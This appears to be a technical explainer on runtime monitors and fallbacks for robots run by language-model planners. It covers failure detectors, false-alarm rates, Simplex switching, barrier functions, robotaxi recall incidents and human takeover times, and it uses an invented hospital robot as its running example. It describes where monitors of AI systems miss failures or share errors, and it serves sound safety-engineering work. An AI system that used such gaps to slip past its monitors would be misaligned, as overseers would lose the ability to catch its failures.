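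The metric is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures detected. Averaged over nine thresholds, *SAFE* scored 0.41 for a VLA called π0, and the remedy raised that to 0.54. Declaring every run a failure would have scored 0.73, though a monitor that always alarmed would be useless. The comparison is a little unfair because F1 gives no credit for staying silent during a good run, and the 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed. Still, a detector that scores 0.41 on these runs is missing many failures, raising many false alarms, or both. For a second VLA, *SAFE* scored 0.75 alone and 0.81 with the remedy, compared with 0.77 for always declaring failure.

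For the hospital, the remedy would mean running test rounds with parked beds, dim lamps and differently worded orders, and using the results to set the monitor's thresholds. This seems well worth doing, but it prepares the monitor only for changes the engineers thought of.

Seligmann and colleagues' method needs no failed runs, which can be dangerous to collect. Besides the distance score, it measures how well successive plans agree. A VLA might plan ten movements, execute four and plan again, so the last six of the old plan cover the same period as the first six of the new one. When a run is going well, the two roughly match. Since an occasional change of plan is normal, the method averages the mismatch over time, keeping 90% of the old average at each step. This delays detection, because after a sudden change the average takes about seven steps to move halfway to its new level. That is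 quick for a VLA that replans several times a second, but the hospital planner needs 2 s per plan, so seven steps take 14 s and the robot travels almost 17 m.

On real tasks, the two scores detected different failures. When one model stacked blocks, plan agreement scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the distance score reached 0.73. When the other model did a drawer task, distance scored 0.90 and plan agreement 0.83. The combined detector, which raises an alarm when either score does, scored 0.81 on the blocks and 0.91 on the drawer. It did worse than plan agreement alone on the blocks because it also raises the distance score's false alarms. Combining the scores makes sense when nobody knows beforehand which kind of failure to expect, as is usually the case.

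Another approach is to show a recording to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts by robot arms, drawn from 14 public sources. The best reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.50. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts touch. Models specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from.

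When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to call the attempt a success, which is the wrong bias for a safety monitor. Letting them reason for longer didn't help. Cropping the picture to the part that shows the outcome improved the best judge by a little over two points. The panel did not include the largest current models, which may do better. The judges also assessed finished attempts, so they could confirm that the robot left a box on the right shelf before it drives on, but would be too late to stop it from dropping the box.

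### Judging whether a strange scene is dangerous

A second model can sort unfamiliar scenes into harmless and hazardous ones, but speed is a problem when this is done live. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) queries a vision-language model without pausing the robot, which allows a query at every planning step. However, each answer still describes the scene as it was when the query was sent.

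An earlier solution was to use two speeds. AESOP, which Sinha and colleagues published in 2024, compares the present situation with previous experience and uses a language model to choose a response to the anomalies, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes. Some of the same researchers have since moved more of the slow work to before the emergency. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, present a system named FORTRESS, which works as follows:

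1. While all is well, a large model lists general kinds of danger for the place, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
2. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, processes those dangers and a stock of descriptions of safe scenes.
3. For each danger, the system sets a threshold distance so that at least a share 1 − α of the safe descriptions lie at least that far away from it.
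4. During operation, an object detector describes what is near the robot, and the system flags the place if the description lies closer to any danger than its threshold.

This way, the system can accept a person and a ladder separately but flag a person standing on a ladder. The last step took 0.011 s on a drone's onboard computer, while listing the dangers took 4 to 16 s, depending on the model. The thresholds need some care because with ten dangers and α = 1%, the system could flag up to 10% of safe scenes if each danger's threshold wrongly flags a different 1%.

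Ganai and colleagues tested the classifier on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, and compared it with asking large models directly:

| Method | Hazards flagged | Safe scenes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 2% | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 13% | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 18% | 0.66 |
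| Asking o3-mini | 95% | 20% | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini | 100% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 89% | 60% | 0.64 |

The first row is impressive, but a team would have to know beforehand which embedding model to choose. Voyage AI's model was the best of the three on invented boat scenes, while OpenAI's was the best on invented road scenes. Choosing the model after seeing the results makes the method look better than it would be in a new building. A hospital that most wanted to avoid missing hazards might even prefer o4-mini, if it could tolerate the false alarms and the delay.

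FORTRESS is also an incomplete monitor. It relies on another component to raise the first alarm, and it can assess only what the object detector describes. If the detector has no label for smoke, it describes a smoky corridor the same way as a clear one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks, of which 10 fall during real exits from the envelope. It detects 95% of exits and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. The expected numbers are

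true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9,

so only 9.5 / 109.4, or about 9%, of the alarms are real. The gate's unnecessary interventions had the same cause, but exits are much rarer than unacceptable proposals, so an even smaller share of these alarms is real. With the best figures in the FORTRESS table, 82% and 2%, about 4% of alarms would be real.

The practical effect depends on how often the monitor runs. The robot makes 120 room entries a day, so one check per entry gives 10,000 checks in about 12 weeks, with roughly one false alarm a day, which the nurses could tolerate. At ten checks a second, 10,000 checks take 17 minutes and the robot gets a false alarm every ten seconds. Engineers therefore learn very little from a percentage measured per run or per scene until they convert it to alarms per day.

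One remedy is to require a second alarm on the next check. If the errors are independent, the numbers become

true alarms: 10 × 0.95² ≈ 9.0

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01² ≈ 1.0,

and 90% of alarms are real. Detection falls from 95% to about 90%, and the alarm comes one check later. At ten checks a second the robot travels another 12 cm. With a model that takes 2 s per check, it travels another 2.4 m.

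Most of the improvement disappears if the errors are not independent, and they usually aren't. A patch of sunlight that triggers a false alarm will still be there a tenth of a second later. If half of all false alarms repeat on the next check, the monitor confirms about 50 false alarms instead of one, and only about 15% of confirmed alarms are real. Missed detections repeat too, since a camera that cannot see a glass wall will miss it on every check.

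Different monitors can also share errors. The distance score of Seligmann and colleagues and the failure score of *SAFE* are both computed from features in a VLA's last layer, so a change that distorts those features could mislead both. The second check should therefore use information that the first did not. For the sunlit floor, it could use the laser scanner, or the same camera after the robot has rolled forward a metre.

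If the robot instead acts when either of two independent monitors alarms, and both are as good as the first one, detection would rise to 99.75%, but less than 5% of alarms would be real. Engineers can choose between the two rules by weighing the harm of missed detections against the disruption of false alarms. If the robot responds to an alarm by slowing down for three seconds, false alarms do little harm, so acting on either alarm is better. If it responds by ending the round and paging a porter, it should act only when both monitors alarm.

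### Graded triggers and restoring authority

The monitor should have options between "carry on" and "stop", because weak and strong warning signs deserve different responses. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) makes wider autonomy conditional on a measurable signal, a control action fixed in advance, and a named owner for escalation. The paper is conceptual and does not test this design principle on a robot. The principle can still help designers notice a common omission, where a dashboard is full of scores that nobody has connected to an action.

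For the hospital robot, the connections might look like this:

| Signal | Weak sign and response | Strong sign and response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input score | Above 95% of test rounds: the planner needs approval for its next action | Above 99% on two checks: suspend the planner | Robot engineer |
| Planner's answers | 2 of 10 differ: run the planner again | 4 of 10 differ: stop and ask | Ward nurse |
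| Progress | 30% behind plan for 5 s: slow to 0.6 m/s | 60% behind for 5 s: start the fallback | Porter |
| Scene judge | Not yet sure: slow to 0.6 m/s, and stop if no verdict arrives in time | Hazard: block the route | Ward nurse |

A direct breach of an ODD limit needs no weak stage, because the ODD table already specifies the response.

Slowing down helps only if the robot learns more about a possible hazard while it can still stop in time. If the scene judge takes 6 s to answer, a robot moving at 0.6 m/s travels 3.6 m while waiting and needs another 0.36 m to stop, so it must send the query at least 3.96 m before the possible hazard. At 1.2 m/s, that distance rises to 8.28 m. If the judge has not answered by the last point at which the robot can stop in time, the robot must stop, because otherwise slowing down only delays its reaching the hazard. The time the fallback itself needs further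 constrains these thresholds.

The planner should regain authority at a lower input score than the one at which it lost authority. Suppose the score varies randomly around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the robot takes one independent reading a second. With a single threshold of 8, about half the readings fall on each side, so the planner would gain or lose authority every two seconds on average. If authority returns only below 6, a chance reading that low occurs about once in nine hours. Requiring a full minute of low readings, as the robot already does for good light, practically rules out a return by chance. A wider gap keeps the planner suspended longer after real trouble has passed, but on a delivery round that means only a few minutes on the simpler fixed program.

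The score can fall while the cause remains, for example when a robot turns its camera away from smoke. The robot should therefore record where and why it lost authority, and a strong alarm about a place should stay in force until a sensor or a person has checked that place.

### Floods, smoke and closed lanes: recognition or response?

Driverless cars have better sensors than any hospital robot, but in 2026 they still drove into conditions they should have avoided. Three recall reports that manufacturers filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, help to separate failures to recognize these conditions from failures to respond to them. The reports are the companies' own accounts.

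According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it away in San Antonio, with no injuries, according to The Washington Times (2026). The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and the recall report describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting a lane that may be impassable.

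The software recognized the water well enough to react, but its response failed. A better water detector might have helped if the car was unsure how deep the water was, but the software had enough information to treat the lane as possibly impassable, and it drove on anyway. It responded weakly and had no rule for what to do if the doubt remained. The report leaves the field for the cause empty, so it doesn't explain why the software was built that way. On the same day, Waymo shrank the ODD while it worked on a final remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. That order makes sense because a weather-based restriction doesn't depend on a car responding correctly to water it has already reached.

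The smoke case is less clear. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox robotaxi met heavy smoke on 20 June that hid an active fire scene not marked with traffic cones. It entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". It found no similar events and released an update on 15 July.

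That wording covers recognition and response together, and the cause field is again empty. The hard braking shows that the car eventually reacted to something, but this could have been a fire engine emerging from the smoke rather than the smoke itself. Most likely, recognition came too late or not at all, but the document does not establish this. The update doesn't settle the question either, because it improved both detection and response.

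NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes both kinds of failure. In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. A record of the closures could have prevented this, because they were scheduled in advance. Waymo's later changes include better identification of planned zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report attributes this to giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so it is unclear whether the cars recognised what the cones meant and drove through anyway.

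Seven cars making the same mistake on one day is also an example of correlated errors in a fleet. An operator who saw the second and third cars follow the first might have taken this as evidence that the lane was open.

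## Designing the fallback

In April, a Waymo car detected flood water, slowed down and drove in anyway. An alarm helps only if the machine has a good response ready, and that response has to work when the planner is least reliable. The usual starting point for designing this fallback is the Simplex architecture, which lets a machine use software that nobody can fully verify.

### The Simplex architecture

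Lui Sha explained the reasoning in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates a verified fallback with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whichever fast program they use.

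Commands to a machine are harder to check, because it may only become clear later whether a steering command was right. Simplex therefore checks whether a simple, verified controller could still recover after the command. If so, the machine executes the command, even if nobody can tell whether it is a good one. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The hospital robot (its figures are again invented) would have three parts: the language-model planner with its usual controller, a small verified program that can brake and drive to a wall bay, and a decision module that switches between the two.

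Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary software is simpler and uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary software can hold it stable.

Engineers have to verify three properties of such a system: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller runs on time, and it works despite every fault on a stated list. The robot's braking program would run late if the language model used too much of a shared processor. The list of faults matters because, for example, a fallback verified with good brakes may stop the robot too late once the brakes wear.

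Simplex is attractive for language models because suppliers replace them often. The hope is that the safety argument concerns only the gate and the fallback, so engineers can replace the planner without redoing the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this benefit "separation" and warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it.

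The switch's settings can accidentally make the safety argument depend on the planner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex design that uses thresholds calibrated in testing. If the hospital calibrated them on the old planner's behaviour, the safety argument would still partly depend on that planner, and a replacement would need new tests.

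### The recoverable set

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the simple controller, if it took over at once, could keep the machine within its safety limits and bring it to a minimal risk condition. A state includes speed as well as position. Suppose the robot is D metres from a wet floor that it must not enter and is moving towards it at v metres per second. It can recover if

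D ≥ 0.3v + v²/2,

where the right-hand side is its stopping distance. At 0.8 m from the edge, the robot is inside the recoverable set at 0.6 m/s but outside it at 1.2 m/s.

Most machines have more variables than this, so engineers estimate the set. *Reachability analysis* computes every state the machine could get into, given a range for each uncertain quantity. If the robot's brakes take hold after 0.2 to 0.3 s and slow it at 0.8 to 1.0 m/s², it will stop from top speed somewhere between

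0.24 + 0.72 = 0.96 m and 0.36 + 0.90 = 1.26 m.

Even the longest stop has to end before the edge, so engineers who trust only these ranges should use 1.26 m. The computation quickly becomes large. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that methods based on a finite set of states suffer from "state-space explosion". For instance, dividing each of six variables into 100 steps gives 10¹² combinations.

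In *Lyapunov analysis*, the designer looks for a quantity that always falls while the simple controller is in charge, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the quantity starts below a certain threshold, it stays below it. Comparing the quantity with the threshold is quick while the machine is running, but the set of states below the threshold usually has a regular shape, so the estimate may leave out many recoverable states.

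A *control barrier function* limits each command instead. Engineers choose a function h of the state x that is zero or more throughout the safe set, and permit only commands u for which

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h is allowed to fall quickly far from the boundary of the safe set, only slowly close to it, and not at all on it.

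For the robot, ignoring delays, a suitable function is h = D − v²/2, the distance that would be left after a full stop. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u ≤ h/v − 1,

where u is the robot's acceleration in m/s². At 1.2 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the edge | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 m | 1.20 | 0 (the robot may keep its speed) |
| 1.50 m | 0.78 | −0.35 m/s² (gentle braking) |
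| 0.72 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex switch would leave the planner in charge down to 0.72 m and then brake fully. A barrier filter brakes earlier and more gently, which is more comfortable for anyone nearby, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes several drawbacks. Near the boundary, a filter can turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. On some machines it also has to solve a hard optimisation problem in every control cycle, and limits on braking or steering may leave no command that satisfies the filter's condition.

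Jäger and colleagues also consider mixing the two controllers' commands, which can make the commands cancel out. If one controller steers left round a pillar and the other steers right, the average of their commands could drive the robot into the pillar.

Their own design keeps the Simplex switch but does the slow reachability computations beforehand. As the robot moves, the decision module uses the stored results to build the recoverable set for the current conditions, and it can choose among several simple controllers. A decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, under 10% of the control period. The researchers tested the design in two kinds of simulation and on a real wheeled robot. It maintained safety when they injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples made errors.

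### How early the robot must switch

The stopping distance assumes that the braking program is already in control. Suppose the monitor needs 0.5 s to detect that the robot is heading for the wet floor, and the switch takes another 0.1 s. At top speed the robot covers

1.2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.72 m

in that time. Adding the stopping distance of 1.08 m gives 1.80 m, so the switching process has to begin at least 1.80 m before the edge.

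If the robot asks the language model what to do, a 2 s call replaces the 0.1 s switch, and the distance becomes

1.2 × (0.5 + 2) + 1.08 = 4.08 m.

Engineers should use the longest delay in this formula, because the average understates the slow cases. The longest decision time that Jäger and colleagues report is almost 150 times their average, but it adds only 5 mm to the switching distance at the hospital robot's top speed. If a language model usually answers in 2 s but occasionally takes 10 s, the longer delay would raise the switching distance to 13.68 m.

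If the robot can detect a wet patch only from 1.5 m away, even an instant switch would be too late at top speed, because detection and braking alone take 1.68 m.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Stopping is only one response, and often a costly one. The hospital robot could have six:

| Fallback | When it applies | What it must not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the plan | One part is unacceptable, such as a visit to a closed room | The planner's agreement, or its own account of which rooms are open |
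| Slow down | Conditions are worse but the necessary sensors still work, as in dim light | A speed command from the planner |
| Hold | The robot needs an answer or a clear path, and may safely stand where it is | A network message to end the wait |
| Retreat | The way ahead is dangerous and the robot can check the way back | A new plan from the language model, or the sensor that failed |
| Use a simpler planner | The planner is outside its validated envelope but the robot is inside its ODD | The language model, or its summary of the ward's messages |
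| Stop | The robot is outside its ODD, or no other fallback is available | The planner or the network; for an emergency stop, also the map and the main battery |

*Hold* is a pause after which the robot may carry on. *Stop* ends the round, preferably with the robot in a wall bay. If the robot cannot reach a bay, it stops where it is, using brakes that engage when the power fails. The ladder runs roughly from least to most disruptive, but the robot does not have to try each step in turn. For example, a fire alarm sends it straight to a bay.

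Each temporary response needs a time limit and a next step. If the robot is waiting for a nurse to answer a question, an onboard timer could end the hold after 60 s and send the robot to a bay. Without the timer, a lost message could leave the robot in a doorway all afternoon.

The robot also needs to check its path when it retreats. The corridor behind it was clear when it drove through, but a porter may have parked a bed there since. The robot therefore needs a working rear-facing sensor or enough room to turn round.

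The equipment a fallback needs depends on where it is meant to end. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* distinguishes faults after which a vehicle should keep driving from faults after which it only has to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). If the hospital has wall bays every 15 m, the nearest is at most 7.5 m away, and the robot can reach it within 12.5 s at 0.6 m/s. A short-range backup scanner and a small battery could be enough for that trip. Finishing a six-minute round after the same fault would require much more backup equipment, so the hospital should decide which faults justify the expense.

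### When a language model chooses the fallback

A fixed ladder works poorly when the right response depends on what a scene means. A flag on a buoy may indicate that divers are in the water, for example, and a program that only avoids obstacles would treat the buoy like any other. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, let a vision-language model choose the fallback for a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour. After an alarm, their system works as follows:

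1. A segmentation program marks which parts of the camera picture are water.
2. Conventional software proposes short, straight paths, removes any that leave the water or pass too close to its edge, and numbers up to 15 of the rest on the picture.
3. The model returns one number, or 0 to hold position.
4. A conventional controller follows the chosen path at 1 knot, about 0.5 m/s, until a remote operator takes over or the alarm ends.

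If the call fails, the answer is in the wrong format, or no path passes the check, the vessel holds position. The operator can override the model at any time with a joystick.

At least 11 people judged which options were acceptable in each of 40 scenes containing divers' flags, people in the water, fires or warning signs. The best model's majority choice from three calls was acceptable in 68% of the scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard.

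With so few scenes, the 95% interval for the model runs from 52% to 80%, so its advantage is uncertain. Its choice fell short of the raters' standard in about a third of the scenes. Holding position, the safe default, fell short in more than half, so a failed call would often have left the vessel doing something the raters did not endorse.

In ten simulated runs of the fire scenes, the model's choices moved the vessel an average of 3.5 m further from the fire within a minute. Holding position left the distance unchanged, and keeping course reduced it by 4.3 m. In the first 10 s, however, the model's choices brought the vessel an average of 0.3 m closer to the fire.

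Christensen and colleagues also ran the whole chain five times on the water, triggering the alarm by hand. The chain worked, but the model they used took about 30 s to answer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better or faster.

FORTRESS, the system that lists possible dangers before an emergency, also prepares its fallback goals in advance. Ganai and colleagues describe how a vision-language model marks possible landing places for a drone, such as empty roofs, during normal flight. This takes about 6 s, and the software stores the coordinates. After an alarm, a conventional planner searches for a path to one of these places that avoids obstacles and the listed dangers. If it finds none, it tries another landing place. In a hardware test, the drone landed on a garden roof and avoided roofs with a fire, a construction area and parked vehicles.

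The search took 1.28 s on average, which would still be slow for the hospital robot if it kept driving. If the switch took 1.28 s instead of 0.1 s, the switching distance would rise to about 3.2 m. The robot should therefore stop before choosing a bay.

Neither study verifies the model's judgement. Conventional software checks the paths, which prevents the model from sending the vessel onto the shore or choosing a landing place that the drone cannot reach. The vessel's check, however, relies on a learned water detector that can misread a picture. Ganai and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the drone will obey the constraints on its path, but the proof does not cover mistakes by the object detector behind those constraints.

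The hospital's best use of a language model is probably to choose among fallbacks that are all tolerable, such as waiting in either of two free bays, because a wrong or late answer then does little harm.

### When stopping causes harm

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual fallback for driverless cars rests on two assumptions, either of which can be wrong: that less movement means less risk, and that everything around the car can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

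Some machines need power to stay safe. A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power may make it fall. If the robot is modelled roughly as a rigid pole with its mass 1 m above the ground, it would tip from a lean of 1 degree to 60 degrees in about 1.5 s, and limp knees would collapse sooner. The robot's fallback should lower the body to the ground before cutting the power, so the leg motors and the balance controller have to keep working throughout the stop. A vessel similarly needs its thrusters to hold position against wind and current.

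A stopped machine can also be in the way. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless car that reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it away by hand. In severe weather in 2024, several cars in the same city pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. A food-delivery vehicle blocked a fire engine in 2025, and the hospital robot could block a resuscitation team in a similar way.

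These cases come largely from news reports and public hearings, so they show how stopping can cause harm but not how often. An opinion piece in Streetsblog gives some evidence of a wider problem, reporting that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. It also cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Both findings can be true because crash statistics do not count a blocked ambulance unless there is a collision.

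Pulling over can also be the wrong fallback. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then began to pull over and dragged the pedestrian. Tandon and colleagues list the case among their incidents and note that the dragging was not fully disclosed at first.

Moving out of traffic is sensible after many faults, but after a collision the car should stay where it is unless it has evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it. Brettin and colleagues argue more generally that a manoeuvre counts as minimising risk only if the vehicle takes its surroundings into account. A manoeuvre that ignores them may still end in a minimal risk condition by luck.

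The hospital can reduce these risks by marking places where the robot should not stop, such as fire doors, lifts and the resuscitation team's route. The robot may still break down in one of them, so a nurse should be able to push it away. If its brakes engage when the power fails, it needs a release handle that staff can find quickly. After any collision, the robot should stay still until someone has looked underneath it.

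### When a whole fleet stops

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., and traffic authorities and company staff went to the scene. Police said in a statement, quoted by AFP in The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026), that multiple cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move.

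Accounts differ on the source of the best-known figure. Reuters (2026) attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video, while AP attributes "more than 100" to a police statement. The police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. However, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed some of the cars being hit from behind.

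*System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reports that by 3 April the authorities were still investigating the cause and Apollo Go had not formally responded in public. These accounts therefore do not show whether the cars stopped because their fallback worked as designed or because the fault disabled it too.

A response that is tolerable for one car can fail when a hundred need it at once. AP describes a passenger who was told on screen that staff should arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and after pressing an SOS button and hearing that staff were on their way, the passenger got out alone. Five minutes might be realistic for a single breakdown, but 20 crews that each need half an hour per car would take two and a half hours to deal with 100 cars. Tandon and colleagues list a smaller case from 2023, in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's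 North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

Hospital robots could fail together if they all relied on one server, so each robot should be able to reach a wall bay using only its own sensors and map. If a floor had six robots and four bays, two robots would be left in the corridor. The hospital should therefore limit the number of robots or add bays. It should also install software updates on one robot first, because a faulty update could disable them all at once.

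### Does a cautious fallback make the machine useless?

A robot that stopped at every doubt would avoid most collisions but deliver very little. Ganai and colleagues compared methods in simulations where a drone had to find a safe path to a roof. One method, adapted from earlier work, was too cautious. It kept 4 m away from every object it detected and often found no path. Another kept only 2 m from obstacles, ignored other dangers, and produced paths that led close to fire engines and a rooftop party. FORTRESS, which distinguishes harmless objects from dangerous ones, produced safe plans more than 90% of the time and failed only where every roof had something dangerous on it.

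Ganai and colleagues themselves adapted the rival methods, and they counted plans in a simulator rather than completed tasks in real use. But the same problem would arise indoors, where one parked trolley would block a 2.4 m wide corridor for a machine that had to stay 4 m from every object.

Underestimating the recoverable set has a similar effect. If the engineers assumed a stopping distance of 3 m instead of 1.08 m, the fallback would take over long before it was needed, and the hospital would lose much of the benefit of its planner. Jäger and colleagues aim to reduce this loss by adapting the set to current conditions and using several simple controllers that can recover from different states.

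A robot that avoids each immediate danger may still be unable to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that existing safety filters focus on local problems such as collisions. It proposes also checking whether, after a command, the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. For the hospital robot, that budget might be battery charge. A long detour round a wet floor could be safe at every step but leave the robot in the corridor with a flat battery, so this check protects safety as well as usefulness.

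False alarms also disrupt rounds. With two false alarms in 40 rounds, the hospital loses 5% of its rounds if each alarm ends the round. If the robot instead drives a 30 m corridor at half speed, each false alarm adds only 25 s.

The better solution is often a more capable fallback. In Sha's sorting example, the verified program sets a minimum level of performance, and engineers can raise that minimum by verifying a faster program. The hospital's fixed program is already a capable fallback, though verifying it takes extra work and it cannot handle unusual requests. If it completes nearly as many deliveries as the language model, the hospital should ask whether it needs the language model for ordinary rounds.

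## Handing over to a person

Many fallbacks end with the robot waiting for help in a wall bay or at a doorway. How well that works depends on what the person has to do. A porter who grabs the handle of a moving robot has a much harder job than an operator who looks at a picture and says whether a door is open.

### Three different jobs

| Role | What the person must know | Time available | If nobody responds |
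|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on the spot, who takes control | What the machine is doing, what is around it and how its controls work | Seconds if it is moving, longer if it stops first | The machine has to stop or pull over by itself |
| Remote assistant, who answers a question | The question, the local rules and what the scene looks like now | Seconds to minutes, if the machine can wait where it is | The machine waits until a timer expires, then starts another fallback |
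| Remote driver, who steers and brakes | The live scene, the delay in the picture and the machine's stopping distance | Fractions of a second, throughout the drive | The machine has to stop safely without the link |

The supervisor of a Level 3 car sits in the driver's seat, while driverless trucks use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which operates such trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if its staff do not answer a truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

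A remote assistant can safely be slow only if the machine never needs the answer to avoid a collision. If the hospital robot asked "is that a person ahead?" while driving towards the person, the assistant would have to answer in time to prevent a collision, as a supervisor must.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have studied handovers to drivers in detail. In a typical experiment, people sit in a simulated self-driving car, often doing another task, and researchers time their response to a request to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. The table gives some of the results it collects.

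| Drivers and conditions | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 520 results pooled from 129 studies | 2.7 s | Averages of 0.7 to 19.8 s |
| 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers | 1.1 s | Manufacturers' averages of 0.8 to 3.1 s |
| Young drivers, urgent situation, light traffic | 2.6 s | Standard deviation 1.0 s |
| Young drivers, urgent situation, heavy traffic | 3.5 s | Standard deviation 1.2 s |
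| Older drivers who were reading, no urgency | 4.3 s | Standard deviation 1.8 s |

The pooled figure comes from a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, they had no device in their hands, the request came as a sound or vibration, or they had already taken over once in the same experiment. A hospital should be careful with these averages, because a nurse who is carrying a tray and last helped a robot a month ago has few of those advantages.

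Takeover times vary much more when the handover isn't urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take control under normal conditions, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. The simulated speed was 70 mph, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. At that speed, a car travels about 60 m in 1.9 s and 800 m in 25.7 s.

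### Why the slow tail matters more than the average

Most people take over within a few seconds, but a few take far longer. A time limit based on the average is too short for those few, who are the most likely to crash. They don't show up in the pooled data, because each of the 520 values is an average over a group of drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could have been much slower and that "collisions are outliers" in the distribution.

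Researchers sometimes remove unusually long takeover times. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) drops the 19.79 s result before training a model on the same data, because no other value exceeds 8.7 s. That makes sense for predicting typical times, but it removes the case a safety engineer most needs to plan for. The meta-analysis also found that the average and standard deviation rise together, so conditions that slow people down tend to make their times more variable.

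Suppose the hospital robot asks for help 120 times a day (its figures are invented, as before). Nurses answer 95% of requests in 30 s, and the other 5% take 10 minutes because the nurse is with a patient. The average is

0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 600 = 58.5 s.

The robot's 60 s hold timer expires six times a day. Training that halved the usual answer time to 15 s would cut the average to about 44 s, but the timer would still expire six times a day. Paging a second, equally reliable person at the same moment would reduce that to about twice a week if the two were never busy for the same reason, though an emergency on the ward could occupy both.

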